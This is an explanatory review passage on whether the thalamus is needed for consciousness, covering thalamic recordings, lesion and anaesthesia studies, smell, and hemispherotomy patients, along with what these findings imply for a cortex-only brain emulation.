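Another possible route runs through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. Recording from the visual cortex, the colliculus and the thalamus in the same patients would help distinguish these possibilities.

The sample is also small, and doctors chose the electrode positions for clinical reasons, so the team may have missed important regions. Years of severe pain could have changed how the men's thalamus worked, although they did not have the epileptic activity that complicates most recordings of this kind. Each electrode contact picks up the combined activity of many neurons, so the recordings cannot distinguish core cells from matrix cells, and some signals may come from more than one nucleus.

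### Attention, readiness and the decision to report

People are more likely to detect a faint image when they are paying attention. Saalmann links the intralaminar and medial nuclei to attention, memory and reward, so activity in these nuclei might have been stronger on trials where the men saw the image simply because they were paying closer attention.

Dolan reports that on trials when the men saw the grating, activity in these nuclei was already more synchronised before it appeared. The thalamus may therefore have affected how ready they were to see it. Griffiths, Zaehle and colleagues (2022, *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex*) similarly found in six other patients that the phase of slow activity in the mediodorsal thalamus and the prefrontal cortex predicted how well the patients would do on a visual detection task.

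Readiness might also explain a difference in reaction times in the 2024 study. Near the threshold, patients moved their eyes an average of 677 milliseconds after the colour cue when they had seen the grating, and 893 milliseconds when they had missed it. They may have been more alert on the trials when they saw it, but they may also have responded faster because they were surer of what they saw, or because the rule for "seen" is easier to apply.

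Fang's team tried to rule out some of these explanations by training a computer program to decode events in the task from the recordings. The program decoded whether a man had seen the grating more accurately than it decoded the grating's contrast, the colour of the cue, or the direction or speed of his eye movement. The comparison with contrast suggests that the signal depended on more than the strength of the image. The results for cue colour and eye direction are less informative, because no program can decode a colour from brain activity recorded before the colour appears. The team did not test whether the program could decode attention.

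The task also does not control for decisions. During the delay, participants cannot choose an eye movement, but they can decide that they saw the image and keep that answer in mind. Stockart and colleagues warn that the early activity might contribute to the P3b, a brain wave that disappears from scalp recordings when researchers account for such decisions. They leave open whether the thalamic response is part of conscious perception, precedes it or results from it.

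Stockart and colleagues recorded from 29 patients and trained decoders to distinguish faces that the patients reported seeing from faces they had missed. When the patients only watched the faces, without reporting what they saw, the same decoders could distinguish stronger images from weaker ones using activity in the ventral visual cortex, but not in the frontal or parietal cortex. A failure to decode information is weak evidence that it is absent. But if the prefrontal response depends largely on having to answer, the thalamic signal that seems to drive it might also have more to do with answering than with seeing.

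### Evidence from other experiments

Earlier recordings make it less likely that the thalamic response was peculiar to Fang's patients. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* describes seven patients with long-term implants in the thalamus. When they reported seeing a faint face, the intralaminar thalamus produced a distinct electrical response that began after about 250 milliseconds, which the researchers called the thalamic awareness potential. One patient showed a similar response to sounds they heard, compared with sounds they missed. In another experiment, surgeons' recordings from 32 patients included thalamic neurons that fired differently depending on whether the patient felt a faint vibration.

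The patients who saw the faces had to report them, but the same researchers also scanned healthy volunteers with functional MRI during a version of the task that controlled for reporting. Whyte and colleagues describe similar signs of awareness in the volunteers' thalamus, though the scans locate them less precisely. This result is the best evidence against the view that the thalamus responds only when someone has to give an answer. The scans cannot show whether the thalamus responds before the cortex, because they cannot resolve differences of a few tens of milliseconds.

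Altering thalamic activity would provide better evidence of cause than recording it. *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with low-intensity ultrasound in healthy people during a near-threshold visual task. The researchers targeted four regions, the upper and lower parts of both the front and the back of the thalamus. Applying ultrasound to the lower front part improved object recognition when the ultrasound was on for a large share of each cycle.

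This suggests that the thalamus can affect perception as well as respond to it, but improved attention could also explain the better recognition. The target also seems to differ from the nuclei that responded most strongly in Fang's patients, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the thalamus plays a role in seeing than it is for the specific gate Fang's team proposed.

### A division of labour within the thalamus

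A gate of this kind could be quite crude, since it only has to let a signal through. Whyte, Redinbaugh, Shine and Saalmann (2024) propose that other thalamic circuits have more detailed roles. In their account, matrix cells support wakefulness and set the threshold for perception, core cells maintain the contents that cross it, and the reticular nucleus limits how many contents can be active at once.

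The evidence on matrix cells comes mainly from mice that Takahashi, Larkum and colleagues trained to lick when they felt a faint whisker movement. Silencing the posteromedial nucleus, the higher-order nucleus involved in apical coupling, raised the mice's detection threshold. Whyte and colleagues infer that a stimulus becomes conscious when matrix cells and layer-5 neurons excite each other enough to make the layer-5 neurons fire in bursts. These bursts did not occur when the mice only licked and received a reward, so preparing to lick probably did not cause them. But silencing the striatum or the superior colliculus, which help produce movement, also raised the threshold, so silencing the posteromedial nucleus may only have made the mice less willing to lick.

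Whyte and colleagues doubt that matrix cells could carry the details of an experience, because the cells reach so many cortical areas. In their scheme, a matrix signal helps a person become conscious of a face or a touch, but the signal could be the same for both.

Whyte and colleagues think loops through core cells also make perception seem continuous. Their clearest example is that the world seems to stay still even though our eyes jump several times a second. Before a monkey moves its eyes, the superior colliculus sends a copy of the command through the mediodorsal nucleus to the frontal eye field, where neurons start responding to the part of the scene that the movement will bring into view. When researchers silenced the thalamic part of this pathway, the neurons no longer made this adjustment. The monkeys still moved their eyes normally, but their perception of what happened around the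 time of the movement was disturbed.

A person who lost this pathway might see a world that jumped about, but would still see something. The same loop also helps animals remember things over short delays, but Whyte and colleagues acknowledge that those experiments were not designed to distinguish conscious experience from later processing. The evidence for core cells therefore bears more on the quality of experience than on whether it occurs at all.

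The reticular nucleus, in the third part of the proposal, makes contents compete, because it inhibits more thalamic cells than excite it. Whyte and colleagues compare the effect to divisive normalisation, in which each group's response is divided by the total activity. A simple version is:

response of group i = dᵢ / (k + total drive to all groups)

Here dᵢ is the excitation that group i receives and k is a constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that k = 4 and a group representing a faint tone receives an excitation of 4. By itself, its response is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5. If a second group, representing a bright flash, receives an excitation of 8, the response to the tone falls to 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25, while the response to the flash is 0.5. If a response must reach 0.4 to become conscious, the person would hear the tone in silence but miss it during the flash.

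Whyte and colleagues conclude that the thalamus cannot be just a background condition for consciousness, and that the cortex alone may not be enough to explain its contents. But the functions they describe do not clearly require a thalamus. A program could carry out the division described above, and the cortex has its own inhibitory cells that might limit competing signals in a similar way. So their proposal gives more reason to think an emulation needs these functions than to think it needs thalamic cells to perform them.

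### A constant signal or one that varies

The macaque experiments raised the possibility that a fixed train of pulses could replace some of what the thalamus provides. In the human recordings, the thalamic signal changes from trial to trial even while the person stays awake. A fixed train of pulses would not reproduce that variation, but whether this matters for consciousness depends on what the variation does.

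Suppose the thalamus contributes only a fluctuating readiness, R, which adds to the visual cortex's response to a grating, E, and the person sees the grating if E + R is at least 10. The person sees a grating with E = 6 when R is 5 and misses it when R is 3. If a stand-in for the thalamus holds R at 3, the emulation will always miss that grating but always see a stronger one with E = 7. It would notice a somewhat different set of faint images than the original brain did, but this alone would be no reason to think it unconscious. If the stand-in held R at 10, the emulation would report gratings that were not there, much like the mice whose apical dendrites Takahashi's team stimulated.

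A builder who wanted to match the original more closely could let R drift at random. *Higher-order thalamic input to cortex selectively conveys state information* provides some support for this simple design. It compares the signals higher-order cortex receives from other cortical areas with those it receives from the higher-order thalamus, and concludes that the thalamic signals selectively convey state.

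Random drift would not reproduce everything in Fang's recordings, though. The largest differences appeared about 200 milliseconds after the grating, so the thalamus was responding to the image or to the cortex's reaction to it. A stand-in would need input from the emulated cortex to imitate this, but it might still be a very simple program that sent the same brief pulse whenever the visual cortex responded strongly enough.

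Such a program could be sufficient because the task used only one kind of image, which in the 2024 version always appeared in the same place for a given participant. The recordings therefore show that thalamic activity varies with whether someone sees a grating, but not that it would differ between a grating and a face. According to The Psychologist, Fang's team itself credits the cortex with much of the richness of human experience.

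The pulvinar provides better evidence of a signal that varies with content. In one experiment that Whyte and colleagues describe, monkeys watched a red disc at the edge of their view. After two seconds a surrounding pattern appeared, which sometimes made the disc seem to vanish although it was still on the screen. Many pulvinar neurons changed their firing when this happened. Neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina, responded only to whether the disc was physically there. In three brain-scanning experiments, people viewed images that can be seen in two ways, and their pulvinar activity differed according to which version they saw.

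If the cortex needs this pulvinar activity, the stand-in would have to send different signals for different percepts rather than a general pulse. But the pulvinar receives much of its input from visual cortex, so its activity may only reflect a percept already formed in the cortex. Researchers could test this by holding pulvinar activity steady while a monkey viewed the disc. If the monkey still reported the disc vanishing and reappearing as usual, the usual changes in pulvinar activity would probably be a consequence of what it saw.

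## Wakefulness, imagery and smell without normal thalamic input

If consciousness needs a working thalamus, an animal or person that loses most of it should lose consciousness. But in several experiments the cortex seemed to work much as usual after losing most of its thalamic input, and smell reaches the cortex without passing through the thalamus. These findings are the best support for the idea that a cortex-only emulation could be conscious. People who think consciousness needs a thalamus can answer each of them, though some answers are much better than others.

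### Rats and cats that lost most of the thalamus

In 2011 Patrick Fuller and colleagues investigated how arousal signals from the brainstem reach the cortex. One possible route runs through the thalamus and another through the basal forebrain. They injected rats with ibotenic acid, which kills nearby neurons but spares fibres passing through. According to *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*, the injections destroyed all but the most lateral or rearmost remnants of the thalamus. The rats still spent normal amounts of time asleep and awake, and their EEG was largely normal except that it lacked sleep spindles.

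Fuller's team also measured c-Fos, a protein that neurons make after a period of activity. Thalamic lesions had little effect on how much c-Fos cortical neurons made while the rats were awake. After large lesions of the basal forebrain, however, cortical neurons made little c-Fos, the rats did not respond to handling, and their EEG slowed to less than one wave per second. Damage to the parabrachial region of the upper brainstem, which sends signals to the basal forebrain, had the same result. The tests could therefore have detected a failure of arousal if the thalamic lesions had caused one.

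The basal forebrain's role as the essential route is less certain. According to *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*, there is no other known report of coma after basal forebrain damage, and researchers studying taste and breathing have destroyed the parabrachial region without reporting coma. But the rats stayed awake without most of their thalamus, whichever pathway was responsible.

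Older experiments on cats make it unlikely that the surviving remnants of the thalamus were enough to sustain wakefulness, as a thalamic theorist might argue. In one experiment, researchers used suction to remove the whole thalamus, including its central part, except for the lateral geniculate nuclei. The cats were awake and moving within one to three days.

The EEG of cats without a thalamus took ten days to return to a normal waking pattern, so for about a week the cats moved around while their cortex appeared to be asleep. Dogs, rats, cats and mice still wake after losing the cortex, according to *A Layered Control Architecture of Sleep and Arousal*, so waking behaviour in a cat without a thalamus is weak evidence that its cortex is conscious.

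The ten-day delay also suggests that the cortex may need time to adapt, and Fuller's rats had that time because their lesions were long-lasting. Another experiment avoided this problem by using lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that blocks nerve signals at once. When researchers stimulated the brainstem of lightly anaesthetised rats, the cortical EEG switched to a faster, waking pattern. Lidocaine in the basal forebrain brought back the sleep-like rhythm, but lidocaine in the thalamus did not prevent the switch. The cortex can apparently activate without the thalamus even with no time to adapt, unless the drug missed an important part of the thalamus.

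A much stronger reply is that an activated EEG does not prove awareness, as Karen Ann Quinlan's case showed. Fuller's team measured sleep, EEG and c-Fos, and a rat in Quinlan's condition might have had normal results on all of them. The experiment is good evidence that arousal does not need most of the thalamus, but it does not settle whether awareness does.

### Activating the thalamus does not always wake an animal

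*Basal forebrain control of wakefulness and cortical rhythms* describes the opposite experiment, in which researchers gave mice an artificial receptor in thalamic neurons that project to the cortex, mainly in the midline and intralaminar nuclei. A drug that acts on this receptor strongly activated the neurons, but the mice did not spend more time awake or take longer to fall asleep. Their fast gamma activity, at 60 to 120 cycles per second, increased during both sleep and wakefulness. So an emulated cortex that produced strong gamma activity might still be in a state closer to sleep than to waking.

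This seems to conflict with the success of thalamic stimulation in anaesthetised macaques. The drug raised activity for a long time without controlling its timing, while the stimulation in macaques delivered pulses at a fixed rate to a small region. The drug may also have activated nuclei with opposing effects. *Mediodorsal thalamus lesion increases paradoxical sleep in rats* reports that injecting glutamate into the mediodorsal nucleus kept rats awake for about an hour, so chemical activation can work in at least one nucleus.

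Waking an animal by stimulating the thalamus would not show that wakefulness depends on the thalamus, because stimulating many other brain regions, and even nerves outside the brain, can have a similar effect.

### A waking pattern without thalamic input

An EEG combines the activity of many neurons, so it could look normal even if individual cells had changed. Constantinople and Bruno (2011), in *Effects and mechanisms of wakefulness on local cortical networks*, recorded from inside single neurons in the part of the rat cortex that processes touch from the whiskers, following the same neurons from anaesthesia into wakefulness.

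Under anaesthesia, the neurons had repeated quiet periods when they received almost no input from other cells. These periods disappeared when the rats woke. In every cell the researchers examined, from layer 2 to layer 6, the membrane voltage then stayed close to the level at which the cell fires.

Constantinople and Bruno found that the quiet periods in rats' cortical activity disappeared when the rats woke, even after the input from the thalamus had been eliminated. Blocking noradrenaline brought the quiet periods back in awake rats, but blocking acetylcholine did not. They concluded that noradrenaline and similar transmitters produce the waking pattern by acting directly on the cortex.

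Experiments on slices of cortex support this explanation. Drugs that imitate noradrenaline or acetylcholine abolish slow waves in a slice, which has no thalamus attached. But a slice differs from a living brain in many ways, and the thalamus can also produce a similar change. In rats anesthetized with urethane, applying such drugs only to the sensory thalamus makes its cells fire steadily, which activates the cortex. The brain may have more than one way to produce a waking pattern, in which case losing the thalamus would remove only one of them.

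This would make a stand-in surprisingly simple in an emulation. The builder could represent noradrenaline by changing the properties of the cortical neurons, without sending them any thalamic signal.

But such a cortex might still lack apical coupling. Suzuki and Larkum abolished this coupling in the same area of awake mice by silencing the posteromedial nucleus. Constantinople and Bruno measured the pattern of input to each cell, which could look normal even if the apical dendrites had become uncoupled from the cell bodies.

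The drug results also suggest that the waking pattern and apical coupling are separate, because blocking noradrenaline disrupted only the waking pattern and blocking acetylcholine weakened only the coupling. The two teams used different species and methods, so the comparison is inexact. Still, a supporter of dendritic integration theory can reasonably say that the rats' cortex was awake but had lost the mechanism that makes its contents conscious.

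That reply depends on the theory being right, and nobody has shown that a touch goes unfelt when apical coupling is lost. The loss of thalamic input was also local, so the whisker area could still receive signals from other parts of the cortex that had their own thalamic input. Those signals may have helped keep it active. An emulation with no thalamus would not have this support anywhere in the cortex.

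### Slow waves and recovery

Evidence conflicts on whether slow waves depend on the thalamus less than waking activity does. In 1993 Mircea Steriade and colleagues found that anaesthetised cats still had strong slow waves in the cortex after the thalamus was destroyed. In 2014 Lemieux, Timofeev and colleagues repeated the test in cats under similar anaesthesia and found that the slow waves did not remain strong.

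David and Schmiedt (2014) explain in *Thalamus and Cortex* how both results could be right. Lemieux's team injected a form of lidocaine into the lateral posterior nucleus of the thalamus and recorded continuously from the cortex it supplies. Slow waves became much less frequent. *The Slow Oscillation in Cortical and Thalamic Networks* adds that in some recordings they almost disappeared, and the remaining waves were less synchronised between neurons. But they began to recover after about 12 hours and were nearly normal by 30 hours. Steriade's team had waited two days before recording, by which time the cortex had probably recovered.

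Lemieux and colleagues saw a similar loss in slabs of cortex they had surgically cut off from the surrounding tissue but left in the brain. Slow waves returned in these slabs too and persisted for weeks.

Anaesthesia is an imperfect model of sleep because the drugs can alter brain rhythms. However, areas of the cats' cortex that kept their thalamic input still produced slow waves under the same drug. Silencing the thalamus also made slow waves less frequent in naturally sleeping rats. *The thalamic low-threshold Ca2+ potential* describes another experiment, in which muscimol in the thalamus almost abolished the slow rhythm in individual rat cortical neurons. The thalamus therefore contributes to slow waves in an intact brain, even though the cortex can eventually produce them without it.

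When Lemieux's team silenced the thalamus, cortical activity faster than 10 cycles per second also fell, and it was still reduced after 30 hours. A thalamic theorist could fairly object that the cortex had recovered a rhythm of unconscious sleep but not the faster activity typical of waking. But the cats were anaesthetised throughout, and may have lacked the noradrenaline that kept the cortex in a waking pattern in Constantinople and Bruno's rats. Fuller's rats, which were not anaesthetised, had largely normal waking EEGs despite much larger thalamic lesions.

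Lemieux's team also built a computer model of the circuit and found two changes that could explain the recovery: stronger long-range connections between cortical neurons, or an adjustment to the channels that leak potassium out of the cells. Changing several other kinds of channel did not reproduce it. The recordings fit the first explanation, because several hours after the injection the voltage in the cats' neurons fluctuated more, as it would if they were receiving stronger input from other cortical cells.

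This matters for a builder who copies a cortex from an intact brain, because its connection strengths are suited to a cortex with a thalamus. Without the thalamus, the emulation would begin like one of Lemieux's cats just after the injection. It would need either the biological processes that let a living cortex compensate or a manual adjustment with the same effect. Otherwise, abnormal activity in the emulation might show only that its settings were wrong, not that a cortex needs a thalamus.

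In the model, removing the matrix cells disrupted slow waves much more than removing the core cells did. The lateral posterior nucleus contains both kinds, so the experiment could not test this prediction.

### Images on the edge of sleep

As people fall asleep, they often see faces or scenes, or hear voices. These hypnagogic images suggest that experience continues for a while after wakefulness starts to fade. In *Thalamic deactivation at sleep onset precedes that of the cerebral cortex*, Magnin, Rey and colleagues (2010) recorded from the thalamus and many parts of the cortex at once while patients fell asleep. The thalamus usually became less active several minutes before the cortex, though the delay varied from person to person, and some areas of the cortex stayed active longer than others. The thalamus may therefore already be less active when hypnagogic images occur.

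Magnin and colleagues suggest that the still-active cortex "probably" produces the images. They think the delay could also explain why people commonly overestimate how long they took to fall asleep. Bownds (2010), in *Our thalamus goes to sleep before our cerebral cortex*, says the cortex is left to "spin its stories" without input from the world. If this is right, people can have vivid experiences while much of the thalamus is in a sleep-like state.

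If someone can describe a sequence of these images that began before they were disturbed, they probably experienced it at the time. People usually describe the images only after waking, when the thalamus is active again, so they might have misremembered them or formed them as they woke. But the same doubt applies to reports of dreams from REM sleep, which researchers accept.

A greater weakness is that the recordings show when the thalamus and cortex changed, but not when any image occurred. If the images came mostly before the thalamus quietened, they would not be evidence that the cortex can produce imagery without an active thalamus. To find out, researchers would have to wake patients during the few minutes between the two changes and ask what they had just been experiencing.

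A quieter thalamus is also still active, and its reduced signal might be enough for a faint or disjointed experience. The patients had their electrodes because of epilepsy, so nuclei that the electrodes missed may have stayed active for longer. The thalamus may therefore still be essential, even if it need not be fully active.

The order also differs when people and animals wake up. In animals, intralaminar neurons start firing faster about ten seconds before the EEG changes from deep sleep to waking or REM sleep. Brain scans of people who had briefly stopped responding showed a consistent sequence of activity across the thalamic nuclei before they responded again. Perhaps the thalamus helps to start a conscious state that the cortex can then maintain for a few minutes. If so, a stand-in for the thalamus might be needed mainly when an emulation starts up.

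Alternatively, the early drop in thalamic activity may mark the loss of contact with the outside world. This would fit the anaesthesia results that Kordas reviews, in which thalamic metabolism tracked whether men were aware of their surroundings. Someone seeing hypnagogic images is conscious but becoming less aware of their surroundings.

### Which structure changes first under anaesthesia

Under anaesthesia, the order appears to be reversed. Velly, Rey and colleagues (2007), in *Differential dynamic of action on cortical and subcortical structures of anesthetic agents*, studied 25 people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes deep in the brain and were about to receive the stimulator that powers them. Thirteen were given propofol and 12 sevoflurane. The researchers recorded the EEG over the frontal cortex and the electrical activity between the lowest and highest contacts of the deep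 electrode, before anaesthesia and at several points during it.

When the patients lost consciousness, the cortical EEG changed greatly, while the deep signal hardly changed. Only measures from the cortex distinguished conscious from unconscious patients. The signal from the deep electrode instead predicted whether a patient would move when a doctor inserted an instrument into the throat to prepare for a breathing tube. Velly and colleagues concluded that unconsciousness mainly involves the cortex.

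PubMed indexes the paper under the subthalamic nucleus, a common target for electrodes in Parkinson's disease, which suggests the deep electrode was there. This nucleus lies just below the thalamus and is not part of it. The highest contact may have picked up some thalamic activity, but the signal cannot show what the intralaminar nuclei were doing, so the study provides little evidence about the thalamus. If the electrode had been in the thalamus, the study would be strong evidence that people can lose consciousness while the thalamus is still working almost normally.

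Even a recording from the right place would leave the cause unclear. Under anaesthesia, a thalamic cell could keep firing while its signals lost their usual effect on apical dendrites in the cortex. The cortex would then change first, although it had lost the use of thalamic input. Firing in the central lateral nucleus also fell in Redinbaugh and colleagues' anaesthetised macaques, which is evidence against the thalamus working normally under anaesthesia.

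### Smell

Smell takes a more direct route to the cortex than sight, hearing or touch. Receptor cells in the nose send signals to the olfactory bulb, at the base of the brain, and the bulb sends them straight to the olfactory cortex. From there, some fibres go directly to the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, and others reach it through the mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus. Odour signals can therefore reach both areas without passing through the thalamus.

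People are conscious of smells, so a sensory signal does not have to pass through the thalamus to become conscious. The mediodorsal nucleus's contribution is easiest to see in people with damage to it. In 2009 Lee Sela, Noam Sobel and colleagues tested 17 people with damage to one side of the thalamus. They detected odours about as well as healthy people of the same age but were worse at identifying them. Those with damage on the right also found pleasant smells less pleasant. Unlike healthy people, the patients did not adjust their sniffs to the odour.

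Identifying an odour requires memory, attention and usually a name for it, so someone could fail that test while still smelling something. Normal detection suggests that the patients' experience of smell survived in an altered form. But each patient still had an undamaged half of the thalamus, which may have compensated, as it seems to after strokes. The objection that the lesions were incomplete is therefore stronger here than for the athalamic cats.

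In rats, researchers can destroy the mediodorsal nucleus on both sides, whereas the human patients had kept half of the thalamus. Rats with this damage can generally still tell odours apart, but they have trouble with harder tasks, such as learning that a different odour now brings the reward. Unlike the patients, who could describe what they smelled, the rats cannot report whether they experience the odours they distinguish.

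These results weaken any theory on which every content of consciousness must pass through a thalamic relay. They are less of a problem for theories that give the thalamus a modulating role, because matrix cells outside the mediodorsal nucleus could still keep the orbitofrontal cortex in a state in which odours can become conscious. Smell would then need the thalamus for the state of consciousness but not to deliver its content. This defence holds because nobody has shown that a person can smell anything without the rest of the thalamus.

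Dendritic integration theory's account of layer-5 neurons does not fit the olfactory cortex, which has only three layers. Fibres from the olfactory bulb end on the outermost parts of the apical dendrites, where the rest of the cortex mainly receives feedback. The theory therefore needs a further claim about where odours become conscious. Its supporters could say that an odour becomes conscious only when it reaches six-layered cortex, such as the orbitofrontal area.

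One patient provides some support for that answer. Wen Li, Jay Gottfried and colleagues reported in 2010 that a person with an injury to the right orbitofrontal cortex had no conscious sense of smell. Odours presented to the left nostril still activated the left orbitofrontal cortex and produced normal bodily responses to pleasant and unpleasant smells. In this patient, at least, a direct route to the cortex was not enough by itself to make an odour conscious, though a single injury cannot establish where smell becomes conscious.

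Smell would be the easiest sense to add to a cortex-only emulation, because an emulated olfactory bulb could connect to the cortex without a substitute for a thalamic relay. The emulation might then detect and distinguish odours, as rats without a mediodorsal nucleus do. But its orbitofrontal cortex would still lack all the other thalamic input that this region receives in every person known to be able to smell.

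## Human cortex disconnected by surgery

The animals that lost most or all of the thalamus kept the arousal systems of the brainstem, which can act on the cortex directly. A small number of people have a large area of living cortex that is cut off from both the thalamus and these arousal systems, which makes it physically the closest thing in a human being to a cortex-only emulation. Surgeons disconnected it to stop severe epilepsy, in an operation called hemispherotomy, and left it inside the skull with its blood supply.

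### The operation

Hemispherotomy is for people, mostly children, whose seizures start in one damaged hemisphere and do not respond to drugs. The cause may be a stroke around the time of birth, a malformation of the cortex, or an inflammatory disease that attacks one side of the brain. Some of these children have dozens of seizures a day, which also disrupt the healthy hemisphere. Surgeons can remove the damaged hemisphere, but they now usually disconnect it instead because this causes fewer complications.

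About 70 per cent of the children stop having seizures. They remain weak on one side and may lose half their field of view, but many do well otherwise. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a boy who, three years after his operation, attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. One connected hemisphere is evidently enough for consciousness, so if an isolated hemisphere is unconscious, its size is probably not the reason.

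In this boy and a younger one, the surgeons worked inwards from the midline. They cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between the hemispheres, and the anterior commissure, a smaller one. They then cut around the thalamus, through the internal capsule, which carries fibres between the cortex and the thalamus, brainstem and spinal cord. They also cut the fornix, an output path of the hippocampus. The long bundles that connect areas within the same hemisphere stayed intact, so areas of the isolated cortex could still exchange signals with each other.

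The surgery does not always isolate the cortex completely. Bayne, Seth and Massimini mention in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020) that a few connections may survive through the hypothalamus and the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross. In some patients the olfactory bulb also stays attached to the isolated cortex, so the cortex could still receive signals about smells.

### Islands of awareness

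A patient can describe only what the connected hemisphere experiences. Bayne and his co-authors ask whether the disconnected hemisphere might also have experiences. They use the term "island of awareness" for a stream of consciousness that is not shaped by sensory input and cannot be expressed through movement. Other candidates for such islands are whole brains kept alive outside the body and cerebral organoids, which are small structures grown from human stem cells. The disconnected hemisphere is a stronger candidate than an organoid in one respect, because it developed in a person with a body and senses. The same would be true of an emulated cortex copied from an adult.

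Consciousness can continue when a brain is almost completely cut off from the body and the outside world. Some people have vivid experiences under ketamine while feeling nothing of their surgery. In severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, patients can become completely paralysed and lose much of their sensation, and some who recover remember having been conscious. But researchers know about these experiences because the patients could describe them later. An isolated hemisphere never regains its connections, so it can never describe any experience afterwards.

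Bayne and colleagues suggest using the magnetic-pulse test, which needs neither sensation nor movement, but the electric current the pulse induces could be risky in a brain prone to epilepsy. Measuring the complexity of the EEG without a pulse is safer, and that complexity also tracks loss of consciousness in sleep and anaesthesia.

The reply *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, 2020) questions whether this would detect subjective experience at all. Researchers validated these measures in people and animals against behaviour or reports, and an isolated hemisphere can provide neither. The objection is fair, but it applies less strongly to a positive result than to a negative one. A response as complex as a dreamer's would be a good reason to take the possibility of experience seriously. A simple response would be harder to interpret, because the cortex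 may need the thalamus to produce a complex one.

### Slow waves in awake children

In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) made the first comparison of the waking EEG over isolated cortex before and after surgery. They selected ten children, aged 2 to 11 at the first recording, from the records of a Milan hospital. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children, and in the other three had disconnected the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes on one side but not the frontal lobe.

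The second recording took place between 7 and 35 months after surgery, 20 on average. The children lay quietly awake, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons. A neurologist removed every stretch that contained epileptic activity, which left at least three minutes of clean recording per session.

The researchers measured the power of waves between 0.5 and 2 cycles per second. They also measured the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply power falls as frequency rises. Over the range they studied, the relation is roughly

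P(f) = c × f^β

where P(f) is the power at frequency f, c is a constant and β is the exponent. If β is −1, power at 10 cycles per second is a tenth of the power at 1 cycle per second. If β is −3, it is a thousandth, so slow activity dominates the signal. The exponent is useful here because a damaged hemisphere often has less tissue. Missing tissue can reduce the power at every frequency, which lowers c, without making the slope any steeper. Earlier studies had also validated the exponent as a marker of consciousness in people who were unresponsive but dreaming under ketamine.

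After surgery, slow-wave power over the isolated cortex rose and the exponent became more negative in all ten children. Neither measure changed significantly over the matching part of the connected hemisphere. Colombo and colleagues then compared the exponents with those of 44 healthy children recorded during a nap. The exponent over the connected hemisphere matched wakefulness. Over the isolated cortex, it fell between the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep and was outside the waking range in nine of the ten children.

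So a child could watch a cartoon with one hemisphere while the other produced the rhythm of deep sleep. In the child with the longest follow-up, that rhythm was still present almost three years after surgery. Any compensation in the living cortex had not restored a waking pattern in that time.

Marcello Massimini, the senior researcher on the study, calls this pattern the "default state" of disconnected cortex in Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* Slices and surgically isolated slabs of animal cortex produce similar waves, but larger slabs are active more often. Slabs of 10 by 6 millimetres were active only once every 10 to 30 seconds or more, while slabs of 30 by 20 millimetres produced a slow wave about once a second. An emulation of a very small piece of cortex might therefore be quieter than an emulation of a hemisphere simply because it contains fewer excitatory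 connections.

The isolated cortex was not in normal sleep, though. It produced no sleep spindles, which depend on the thalamus, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of sleeping children. Colombo and colleagues think the waves may start at many separate places in the cortex because no thalamus synchronises them.

### Could the isolated cortex be dreaming?

Slow waves are a reasonable sign of unconsciousness, because their silent periods interrupt the exchange of signals across the cortex. Doctors rely on them to adjust the depth of anaesthesia. But Massimini himself says the inference is "not watertight". People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have large slow waves while awake and conscious.

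In studies, people woken repeatedly from non-REM sleep reported a dream on 12 to 45 per cent of awakenings and no experience on 22 to 50 per cent. On the rest, they felt they had experienced something but could not say what. A recent survey found that people woken from the deepest stage reported no experience about 70 per cent of the time. An exponent typical of deep sleep therefore lowers the probability that the isolated cortex is conscious, but leaves it well above zero.

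The type of slow wave may be more informative. Large, steep waves that spread across the cortex and are followed by a burst of fast activity tend to accompany dreams. They probably reflect arousing input from the brainstem and thalamus. Small, shallow, local waves tend to precede reports of no experience. The waves in the isolated cortex look more like the second type. Colombo and colleagues could not establish this with only 19 electrodes over the whole head, and they recommend using many more.

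Scalp recordings can also miss activity in small areas. During sleepwalking and similar episodes, electrodes inside the brain have detected patches of waking activity that the scalp EEG barely shows. The only comparable recording from isolated human cortex comes from a patient whose surgeons had disconnected part of a frontal lobe. Electrodes inside that tissue instead detected bursts separated by silence, a pattern otherwise typical of very deep anaesthesia and coma.

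A preprint of the study, *Hemispherotomy*, presented the results as a challenge to the idea that the operation could create an island of awareness. The published paper more cautiously describes "provisional" support for absent or reduced awareness. That caution seems right, since the study had only a few minutes of EEG from each of ten children. The researchers also suggest testing whether the isolated cortex can tell familiar odours from unfamiliar ones in patients whose olfactory pathway survived. A hemisphere that received odours would not strictly be an island, but the test would at least show what the tissue can do.

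### Preserved networks

Brain scans at first seem to favour the opposite conclusion. Blauwblomme and colleagues scanned their two patients with functional MRI about three years after surgery. Blood flow in the isolated hemisphere was a little over a third of the control average in one boy and about three-quarters in the other. Yet activity still rose and fell together in areas that normally work together. The isolated cortex had no detectable functional connection with the thalamus.

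The team also trained a program to tell minimally conscious adults from vegetative ones, and applied it to each hemisphere of the older boy. It gave the isolated hemisphere a 0.65 probability of belonging with the minimally conscious patients, and the connected one 0.96. The program could only choose between these two disorders, even though the connected hemisphere belonged to a fully conscious teenager. This makes the 0.65 hard to interpret, and the researchers treat the result as only indicative.

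In a larger study from June 2026, *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy. Only eight had an isolated hemisphere with enough undamaged tissue to analyse, and one of these eight was scanned about 16 years after surgery. The default-mode network is a group of areas that become more active when people daydream or remember. Activity in these areas was as closely correlated within the isolated hemispheres as in healthy volunteers. Normally, activity in the network also tends to fall when activity in certain other areas rises, but this opposition was much weaker in the isolated hemispheres.

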